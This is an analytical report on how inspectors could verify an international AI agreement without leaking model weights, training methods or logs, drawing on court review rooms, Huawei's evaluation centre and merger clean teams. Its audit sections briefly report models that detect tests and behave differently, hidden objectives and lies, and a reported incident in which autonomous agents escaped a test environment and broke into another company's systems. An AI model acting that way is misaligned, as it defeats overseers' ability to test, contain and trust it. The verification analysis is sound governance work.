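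The pace has also increased. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 published some scores from Anthropic's own version of this index in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 by November. Someone who stole Fable 5 in June would have been 9.5 points behind Anthropic's best product five months later, a bigger gap than the 6.5 points between OpenAI's successive models o1 and o3.

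The same scores suggest that a spy would most want the weights of an unreleased model. In November Anthropic had one that scored 186.3, well above anything it sold. An inspector who visited only the data centres that serve customers might never come near its weights, but one who checked research computers could.

Ageing does less to reduce the security risk, because a model does not become less capable when a better one arrives. A model that could find flaws in hospital software in June can still find them in November, unless the hospitals have fixed them.

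### What a training method is worth

A thief who steals weights gets one model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. How much this difference matters depends on whether AI improves mainly because developers use more chips or because they find better ways to use them.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents data on Anthropic's progress since 2023. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, concludes that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay among the leaders without exceeding that figure in any single training run. But Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI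 research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic training data and later stages of training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast the algorithms improve. They combined 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is the benefit of extra computing power, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. To find k, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability came mainly from computing power. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

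e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a rival that learned all the methods behind a six-month lead would benefit as much as if it had √6, or about 2.4, times as many chips for training. An inspector could remember some of those methods after leaving the site.

However, the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' results range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, so a six-month lead could give anything from no advantage to a sevenfold one. Their measure of methods also includes better training data, which nobody could memorise. One leaked idea would usually be worth much less than the whole lead.

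Some individual ideas have been very valuable, though. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's index and o1 scored 142.5. Most of the difference came from a later stage, in which OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems before answering. OpenAI kept the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1. A valuable method can therefore soon lose its value as a secret, even if nobody steals it.

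The value of a method also depends on who learns it. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A criminal group with one server would gain little from such a method and would rather have the weights. A rival power with large data centres might prefer the method, and such a power is the most likely to send inspectors under an agreement between the United States and China.

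Developers keep this knowledge from readers even in reports they have agreed to. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, examine internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". An international inspectorate would face the same problem with its reports, because other governments would expect to see the evidence behind a finding.

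What counts as secret can also change within weeks. AI developers had treated the curves that show how their models' prediction errors fall over time as some of their most sensitive data. OpenAI then published its curve on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. Classifying information indefinitely, as the OPCW does, would therefore suit few AI secrets.

Honest inspectors could leak methods too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. An inspector who has seen one firm's solution to a problem may find it hard to ask another firm about that problem without revealing something. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can probably manage such risks with controlled access, confidentiality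 agreements and escorts. Their evidence comes largely from other industries, where a visitor is less likely to see a secret worth several months' lead over a foreign power.

### Close to the running hardware

Someone who could tamper with a rack of computers might be able to copy the model weights, even though an inspector walking past can't see them. Jain and colleagues explain that a model in use stays in the chips' memory for long periods, normally without encryption, because the chips need to read it quickly for every reply. An attacker with physical access could try to read the memory or intercept data as it moves between components. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a complete neural network by intercepting data in this way, without interfering with the software.

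The risk is lower while a model is in training, because the weights keep changing and the developer usually keeps them in a few closely controlled places. Once the model is finished, the developer puts identical copies in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Inspectors checking how a state uses its chips would probably visit many of these sites.

Some chips offer confidential computing, a hardware feature that encrypts data in transit and controls which programs can read the memory. It does not encrypt the chip's main memory, so a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware might still recover the weights. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing adds a delay of about 10–20%, and say that most operators don't use it. Their own software, CloakLM, scatters and shuffles the weights in memory so that a raw copy is hard to interpret. In their tests,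 the models ran at nearly normal speed. CloakLM does not stop an attacker who controls the operating system, and its designers aim only to make theft harder.

A short, escorted visit probably poses only a modest danger. Cloud technicians already work near the same machines every day, with more time and better reasons to open them. Equipment that inspectors leave behind would be more worrying. Baker and colleagues describe verification devices that would intercept data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use, to check that a data centre was doing what its owner declared. A device that intercepts this data is also well placed to steal it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides vet the devices and tightly restrict what they can do. If the vetting missed a hidden function, a thief would have access for months instead of a few days.

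### Thieves who do not need an inspection

AI companies already face serious threats, so the risk from inspectors has to be weighed against the thefts that could happen without them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, sets out a scale for these threats and is still the usual reference.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
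| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading states' intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

Progress since then has been limited. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. An inspector who secretly worked for a major intelligence service would be a level 4 or 5 threat and would also have permission to enter the building.

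AI companies know that their security needs work. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei's announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), adds that no security incident prompted the delay. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government should stop treating AI companies' security as a private business decision and take responsibility for it.

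An incident at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how an intruder might learn a firm's secrets without accessing the weights. On 30 September, the company found a recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television, and on 9 October the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer meant to do with any recordings, and OpenAI had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Whoever planted the recorder would not have needed a fast connection, because an hour of discussion among executives or researchers fits in a very small file and could reveal plans and methods.

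A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities as an ordinary customer, through distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A million answers of 1,000 words would take up about 6 GB, a small fraction of the 200 GB of weights, and the developer's own service would deliver them. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were systematically distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

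Distillation is a less effective way to steal a model than copying its weights. The rival needs a capable model to start with and chips to train it, and the result may be weaker than the original on subjects the rival didn't ask about. The developer can also block suspicious accounts. Distillation can't be used on a model that the developer has never released, so a rival would still have a strong reason to recruit an inspector to steal unreleased weights.

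An inspection could do less extra harm only while these other routes stay open, so foreign inspectors would account for a larger share of the risk as firms became more secure. Suppose a firm has a 30% chance of losing its weights to hackers or employees in a given year, and inspections add a separate 2% chance. The total rises only to 31.4%. If better security cut the first figure to 1%, the same inspections would triple the total to about 3%. The two risks may also be linked, because an inspector who learned how a site's defences work could tell hackers.

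## Do inspectors need the model weights at all?

Inspectors could check compliance with most rules an AI agreement might contain without seeing or copying any model weights. A limit on the number of chips, for example, doesn't depend on what a model contains. Checking a ban on some dangerous property inside a model requires examining the model itself, but a computer could run the test and show the inspectors only the result.

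### Four checks

Baker and colleagues are concerned with large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months. They divide its verification into four checks:

- The host produced its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties the rule requires.
- The host has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres.
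- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could break the rule.

Only the check on required properties concerns what a model contains or can do, and some rules don't require that check. To find a hidden data centre, states would need chip sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers, and giving inspectors the weights would not help. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simple enough to start with little preparation, though the value of both depends on how many people are helping to cheat and how loyal they are. Interviews can also expose secrets, since an engineer may have to describe a project to show that it is legal.

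Technical tools tend to cover only part of the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that pass in and out of a group of AI computers, which would provide raw evidence of what the computers did. Inspectors would still need other methods to decide whether that work broke a rule and to check whether the host had other computers elsewhere.

The table applies the four checks to six possible rules. The entries are inferences from the framework, because no agreement yet specifies what a host must show.

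| Rule | Least information that could show compliance | Weights | Code | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips | Number, type and location of all chips | No | No | No |
| Cap on training computation | Operations in each run, and an account of the chips' other time | Samples, for a machine to check | Samples, for a machine to check | Totals |
| Halt to training | Evidence that chips ran only approved, unchanged models | For a machine to check | Code that runs the models | Samples of traffic records |
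| Limits on research computing | Chip-hours spent on each kind of work | No | Samples, to check the labels | Yes, in detail |
| Safety test before release | The result, and evidence that the released model is the one tested | The test runs the model | No | Records of which model serves customers |
| Ban on a property inside the model | The result of a test on the model's internals | The test reads them or their effects | Possibly, with training data | Rarely |

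How the information reaches the inspectors is a separate choice. Shih and colleagues describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Broadly, these rely on people examining the evidence, the host supplying a mathematical proof, or equipment in the data centre producing the evidence. For a cap on training computation, an auditor could read job records, the host could prove that the total was below the cap, or meters could record the chips' activity. The auditor would learn much more than the total, but could start sooner.

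### Counting chips and operations

At a declared site, a limit on the number of chips is the easiest rule to check without exposing secrets. Inspectors could check a random sample of the serial numbers on the host's list against the chips themselves. If 1% of the entries on a long list were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The host would reveal how much computing power it has, which rivals would like to know, but nothing about its models.

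A cap on training computation is harder to check because the number of operations depends on how efficiently the firm uses its chips. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips and a cap of 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the firm kept its chips usefully busy 40% of the time. It could hide this figure by letting inspectors count every chip as if it ran at full speed. But it would then reach the cap after

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 58 days,

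instead of about 145 days at its true efficiency. The firm would give up three-fifths of its permitted training to keep one number secret. It would probably rather show the number to a machine that reported only whether the total was below the cap.

Checking each run's total isn't enough, because a firm could train a model up to the cap, save the weights and declare the next stage as a new run. Inspectors could ask for a commitment to the weights at the start and end of each run. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. If the new run started from the old run's final weights, its starting commitment would match the old run's final one, and inspectors could add the two totals together.

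However, changing a single weight between the runs would produce a completely different commitment. A trusted machine would therefore have to confirm that each run started from random weights and repeat short, randomly chosen parts of the run with the real code and data. The inspectors would learn only whether the results matched.

### Running only approved models

An agreement might halt the training of new models but let companies keep serving customers with existing ones. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with the similar aim of halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Under such an agreement, inspectors would need to know that data centres were only running finished models, a process called inference.

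Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses "inference-only verification" to mean methods for confirming that monitored chips run only permitted models. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so a machine that holds the approved weights can repeat a recorded computation and check whether the reply matches.

The inspectors themselves need to see very little. Under the design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, they receive signed fingerprints of the data centre's records, while the host keeps the originals, which contain business secrets and customer data. The inspectors later pick some records at random, and the host enters them into a secure environment that reports in an agreed format. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, such a system could distinguish training from inference, or check that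 only approved models run, and only for permitted uses.

Random checks are effective because the host can't predict which records the inspectors will choose. Suppose a data centre runs a billion computations a day and the machine repeats one in a million, or about 1,000. If the host slipped in 3 million unauthorised computations, only 0.3% of the total, the machine would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

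Inspectors could also obstruct training without examining any model, by limiting traffic between racks of chips. When many racks train a model together, they normally exchange updates about as large as the model. An update for a model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, is 1 terabyte and takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Sending text replies to users requires far less bandwidth. But developers can compress the updates and exchange them less often, so it is hard to say how much a limit would slow training.

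These methods are still some way from being reliable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three targets and argues that states would have to meet at least one to be confident of slowing training substantially:

- accounting for more than 95% of the chips' computation
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- repeating enough outputs to reduce the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%

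Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to restart. David claims no expertise, but the reasoning is sound, because if nobody can tell inference from training, the only sure way to stop training is to stop both.

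The best-known plan to start with inference appears in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Lui reports that the plan starts with inference-only checks and introduces verified training later, and that specialists are increasingly interested in this order. Lui warns against devoting all or most technical and political effort to this approach, but does not call it useless or urge an immediate move to verifying training. Lui thinks verifying training is arguably more demanding but would allow some training to continue.

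That advantage could determine how long an agreement lasts. Governments that could verify only a complete halt would have to forbid all training, including training that makes models safer, or permit training they couldn't check. They would also have to decide which models to approve, and that requires testing the models. A hidden project could still distil the approved models. Inference-only checks are a reasonable first tool for an emergency pause but a poor basis for a lasting agreement.

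AI Futures Project would also make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Inspectors would then have few algorithmic secrets left to leak, though weights and customer data might still need protection. Amodo, a firm that builds verification hardware, would instead have the parties agree on only a few claims that outsiders could check. The host would withhold its weights, training data, customer data and unrelated details of its infrastructure. Companies are far more likely to accept Amodo's approach, since publishing all research would reveal the methods they most want to protect.

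### Auditing computing logs

During a halt to large training runs, researchers could keep improving their methods in small experiments. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that unused improvements would accumulate. They could cause a sudden jump once training resumed, or a rival state could steal them in the meantime. Lifland therefore favours limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which requires a reliable account of how they use their chips.

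In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job on its chips and have AI systems and employees classify the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. The company would then publish the share of its computing power devoted to each purpose, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In an illustrative disclosure, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research into more capable AI and 19% on serving customers.

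An outside check is essential because a company could hide research by mislabeling it. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

The logs contain much more than the published shares. Dean and Larsen give some invented entries, including these:

| Kind of work | Chip-hours | Model, code or data |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 96,000 | train.py, web-mix-v9 |
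| Serving a customer | 310 | m5, 41 million tokens |
| Internal use of a model | 45 | m6-preview, 6.2 million tokens |
| Research | 12,400 | evals.py, rl-envs-v2 |

A token is a word or word fragment. A competitor who read real entries like these would learn that the company was already using a successor to its current model, and that it had put almost eight times as much computing power into one research job as into another. Over several months, the logs would show which lines of research the company was expanding and which it had dropped. They also list the owner of each research job, so a foreign intelligence service would know whom to approach.

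To check a limit on research computing, foreign inspectors might need only the totals, but they would have to open some of the entries to test those totals. They might also have to read code, because a job labelled as safety research could make models more capable. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary between safety and capability research is hard to define. Checking the limit could therefore expose more valuable secrets than a safety test that runs on the weights, even though inspectors would not need the weights.

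The proposed public reports would include descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not make AI more capable. Larger projects would be more likely to appear. If the company made 30 independent draws, a project that used 10% of the computing power in this category would have a 96% chance of being selected, compared with 26% for one that used 1%. The descriptions would help auditors catch a large disguised project, but auditors could easily miss a small one.

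Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under significant pressure. In the blog version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they are not very confident in any given detail, so the 6% figure is best read as a target.

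The seriousness of a 6% error would depend on the size of the company and the rule. Suppose the error is 6% of the company's total computing power. At the rates in the earlier example, a firm with 10,000 chips could hide about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a year, well below the training cap of 5 × 10²⁵. A firm with 100,000 chips could hide about 8 × 10²⁵, enough for a training run that exceeded the cap. The blog version also discusses limiting research into more capable AI to 15% of a company's computing power. Under that limit, a firm that reported 15% might be using 21%.

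Lifland thinks nearly every proposal short of switching off the chips needs verified records. Even a rule about safeguards could fail if a company removed them on unmonitored chips. Some form of log audit is therefore hard to avoid.

### Testing a model before release

A required safety test needs the model to run, but inspectors don't need to see its weights. They send the model questions, collect the replies and calculate a score. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for tests of a model's most troubling capabilities, such as writing attack code, before release, and recommends tamper-evident records of which model a company ran. Such records matter because a host could submit a harmless model for testing and release a more dangerous one. A cryptographic commitment to the tested weights would let a machine check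 later whether the same model was serving customers.

The inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the host saw the questions in advance, it could train the model to do well on them, and questions about weapons could themselves be dangerous. Amodo therefore lists evaluation sets among the things a verification scheme should keep secret.

A model that passes the test may still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can robustly verify that a model scores below some limit, experts still have to establish that the limit addresses the danger. For example, a model might refuse to answer questions about weapons during the test but answer them after a thief retrained it. If the rule covered this risk, inspectors would need a test in which a machine retrained a copy of the model and then questioned it.

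### When questions are not enough

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, in which an auditor sends queries and sees only the replies, is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible queries, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. White-box access lets an auditor study what happens inside the model.

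Goyal, Cen and Ho found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the benefit of deeper access depends on the task. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the number of queries, the size of the probe and the depth of its access to the model. At the deepest levels, the probe read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while handling a query, but did not receive a copy of the weights.

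| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether a developer reported the response to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detect lies in a model's replies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one hidden layer |

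Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one of these resources for another. A host that refused to reveal a model's internals could offer more queries instead, and this might work well for the fairness task. It would work poorly if inspectors suspected the host of swapping the replies, because access to the internals was decisive for detecting swaps. Rival states are more likely to worry about swapped replies than about fairness.

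Deeper access didn't always help the probe detect kinds of lies it had not seen in training, but using a larger probe still helped. The researchers also had examples they knew were lies or honest replies, while inspectors examining a secret model might have none.

The strongest evidence for deep access comes from an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues describe, in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. This supports using white-box tests when a rule bans something inside a model. But the successful team also had the training data, so the result does not show how much the weights contributed. Finding one hidden objective also does not show that auditors could certify that a model has none, which a ban would require.

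White-box tests by foreign inspectors would require much more access than OpenAI gave outside investigators after a serious incident in 2026. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

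### Seeing the weights or testing them

A person would learn almost nothing by looking at the weights. Reading the 400 billion numbers in the earlier example, at one a second, would take more than 12,000 years. The main danger is that someone copies the weights. Inspectors want access so that a computer can run tests, and the weights can stay with the host during those tests.

The results can leak information too. Inspectors who took away raw activations would have a large amount of data about how the model works. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but a dishonest inspector could write a test whose answers revealed a secret one bit at a time. Copying the 200 GB model this way would take 1.6 trillion answers, but copying a training method described in 300 bytes would take only 2,400, if the test could read the file that contained it.

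The host should therefore limit how many answers each test can return and which files it can read, and inspect the test's code before running it. But the inspectors may want to hide their test from the host. In that case, the inspectors would have to entrust their test, and the host its weights, to a machine that neither side could control alone.

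## What do source-code review rooms and clean teams show?

A computer can test secret weights, but a person has to read some other kinds of evidence. For example, an inspector who suspects that a company has mislabelled a research job may have to read the job's code. Companies already let outsiders read such secrets, usually in one of two ways. A review room is a controlled room where outsiders read secret code or data on isolated machines and take away little or nothing. A clean team is a group of people who may see a rival's secrets but stay out of competitive decisions.

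### Reading a rival's code in a lawsuit

When one technology company sues another over a patent, its experts may need to read the other's source code (the human-readable text of a program) to find out whether the product uses the patented invention. The companies are often competitors, so the judge issues a protective order that sets who may read the code and under what conditions. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent cases that many parties adapt.

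Under the model order, the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet or network connection, in a secured room, usually at its lawyers' office. The other side's experts may read and search the code there but may not copy it to another device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure nobody copies the code. The experts can request paper copies of limited portions they need for court filings or testimony. They must lock up the paper and keep a list of everyone who has seen the code.

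Parties often agree on a page limit as well, which protects code much better than ideas. Suppose an order allows 500 pages and each page holds 3 KB of text. The experts could take away 1.5 MB, or 3% of the 50 MB of training code in the earlier example. They couldn't reconstruct the program from that, but 1.5 MB is 5,000 times the size of a training idea that fits into 300 bytes.

The order protects ideas by restricting who may read the code. An expert may not be a past or current employee of either party or of a competitor. The side that hires the expert must tell the owner the expert's name, employer and recent clients before the expert reads any code. The owner can object, but if the two sides can't agree, the owner must persuade the judge that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need for that expert. A company in court therefore has less say over who reads its code than a state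 has over who inspects its plants, since a state can refuse an OPCW inspector without giving a reason.

Anyone who reads the most confidential technical material may also face a patent prosecution bar. Under the model order, that person may not help write patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. Without the bar, a lawyer who had read the code could word a new patent to cover the rival's product, perhaps without meaning to. A federal appeals court in Washington wrote in *FTC v. Exxon* (1980) that it is "very difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize" what it has learned. An AI agreement could bar inspectors who had read training code from working on training methods for a similar period.

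### When protective orders fail

Careless handling can expose secrets even under a strict court order. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Apple gave Samsung's outside lawyers the confidential terms of its licence with Nokia. In 2012 the lawyers sent Samsung an expert's report without blacking out all the terms. More than 50 Samsung employees, including executives who negotiated licences, received the terms. The judge did not find that Samsung had deliberately misused them, but ordered Samsung's side to pay about $2 million towards Apple's and Nokia's legal costs.

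A court also cannot enforce a protective order against people outside its jurisdiction. Six4Three, a small app developer, obtained internal Facebook emails while suing the company in California, where a judge had sealed them. In November 2018 its founder travelled to London with copies. A House of Commons committee investigating disinformation used Parliament's powers to make him hand them over, and published about 250 pages the next month. The California judge could punish the founder but not the committee. An inspector who went home with another country's secrets might face a similar demand from their own government.

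### Searching OpenAI's training data

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained models on its articles without permission. The newspaper's lawyers and experts had to search for those articles in OpenAI's training data, which the company treats as a trade secret.

Authors suing OpenAI in a separate California case agreed to rules much like those for source code. They could inspect the data on an offline computer in a secured room, without phones or cameras. OpenAI provided two virtual machines for the Times and the Daily News, another publisher. Virtual machines are parts of a larger computer system that behave like separate computers. The publishers' experts ran their own search programs on them.

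On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of these machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The publishers told the court that they could no longer use the recovered material to show where their articles had gone into the models. They had spent more than 150 hours on the search since the start of the month and would have to redo about a week of it. OpenAI replied that a settings change requested by the publishers had caused the problem and that no files were lost. The publishers said they had no reason to think OpenAI had acted deliberately.

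An accident like this would be much more serious in an international inspection, because a suspicious state couldn't tell it from sabotage. The host needs to keep its data on its premises, but it doesn't need sole control over the inspectors' results. Inspectors could avoid the problem by locking a second copy of their working files in a sealed container at the site, as the OPCW does with some plans and photographs.

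The judges in the case could also widen access when they thought it necessary. In late 2025, one of them ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, despite the company's objections about user privacy. The two sides in an arms-control dispute would have to negotiate such a step.

### Governments that read foreign software

Governments have long worried that foreign software might contain a back door, a hidden way for its maker or a spy to get in. Since 2003 Microsoft has let approved governments, including those of Russia and China, examine the source code of Windows. It later opened centres where officials can read and test code on its premises, first at its American headquarters in 2014 and then elsewhere, including Beijing.

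Part of the Windows source code appeared online in February 2004, but Microsoft said the leak was unrelated to its programme for governments. Traces in the files pointed to Mainsoft, a business partner that held its own copy under licence. A review room is meant to make such copies unnecessary.

Reviewers can do harm without copying any code, because they can find mistakes in it that an attacker could exploit. In October 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a contractor for a Russian defence agency review ArcSight, a program the US military used to detect cyberattacks. The company said it had supervised the review at a centre outside Russia and no code had left the building. Reuters found no attack that resulted from the review. Another American company, Symantec, had stopped allowing such reviews because it considered the testing laboratory too close to the Russian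 government. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon's suppliers to disclose whether they had shown their code to certain foreign governments.

The US government banned products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from federal networks in 2017. The company tried to win back trust by opening its code to outsiders, starting with a centre in Zurich in 2018. Visitors can read the code and rebuild the program to compare it with the version that customers download. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of the software in June 2024, because the company has to obey Russian law and none of the safeguards on offer removed that risk. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and updates itself constantly, so a visitor who finds nothing wrong with the current code knows little about later updates.

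### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain went further with Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment its phone networks used. The evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports* says that the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, directs the centre's work and that an independent board oversees it.

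The centre's staff generally need Developed Vetting, Britain's most detailed security clearance. A post on the software blog The Shape of Code, *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), asked whether the centre's real purpose was to find flaws that GCHQ could use for spying. The post offered no evidence, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because a reviewer who works for an intelligence agency can either report a flaw to the owner or keep it for an attack.

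The centre's main difficulty was showing that the code it reviewed was the code in use. Programmers write source code, and a tool called a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of instructions that a machine runs. People can't easily read a binary, so the reviewers studied the source code. To check that it matched the binary in Britain's networks, they had to compile it themselves and compare the results. The government wanted the centre to be able to do this routinely, according to a statement quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

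That comparison is straightforward only if a build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code always produces the same binary. Ordinary tools often insert dates, file locations and other details that differ between builds, and Huawei's process did not control them well enough. The oversight board therefore couldn't properly verify that the two matched. Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* points out that Huawei could have supplied clean code for review while running a version with a back door. The same hardware could also run different software versions in different parts of a network.

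The reviewers still learned a great deal. In one product they found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, some long out of date. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's finding of "serious and systematic defects" in the company's engineering. The board did not attribute these defects to Chinese state interference. ITPro describes a later flaw "of national significance" that Huawei fixed before anyone exploited it. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on matching binaries to source code during 2020, but no overall improvement in software quality.

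By then the centre had been open for ten years, and the government had already decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main reason was that American sanctions would cut Huawei off from familiar chips and make its future equipment even harder to assess. A good review centre can inform a political decision, but Huawei's cooperation did not keep it in the market.

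Part of this problem would be easier for AI inspectors, because a commitment can tie the tested weights to the model that serves customers. But it would be much harder to show that a particular piece of training code produced those weights. Repeating a large training run could take thousands of chips several months, and small rounding differences would probably prevent an exact match even if the host were honest. Inspectors who had read the training code would therefore still need a trusted machine to run spot checks confirming that this code produced the weights.

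### Clean teams in mergers

Two companies planning to merge need to know each other's costs, prices and customers to value the deal. But they remain competitors until it closes, and competition law limits what they may share. If the deal collapses, each might use what it has learned against the other.

A clean team handles the most sensitive figures. Its members are usually outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes joined by retired employees or by staff with no role in pricing, sales or strategy. They study the raw figures in a restricted online data room and write summaries, and a competition lawyer checks each summary before anyone running either business can see it. A summary might give the total saving from combining two warehouses, but not what either company pays per delivery. Employees on the team often agree not to take certain jobs in sales, pricing or planning for six months to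 two years if the merger fails.

Even a summary can give away a secret if the readers receive more than one. Suppose a report puts the average cost of a product at $100 across three factories, and a later report adds a fourth factory and gives an average of $110. Anyone can work out the cost at the fourth factory:

4 × $110 − 3 × $100 = $140.

An AI inspectorate that published a company's total training computation before and after a single run would reveal the size of that run in the same way. Its reviewers would have to check each report against everything already released before approving it.

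American courts have accepted careful exchanges of information between companies discussing a merger. In *Omnicare v. UnitedHealth* (2011), a pharmacy company alleged that two insurers had used merger talks to coordinate against it. The appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the insurers shared mostly general or averaged price information and used outside lawyers to filter it.

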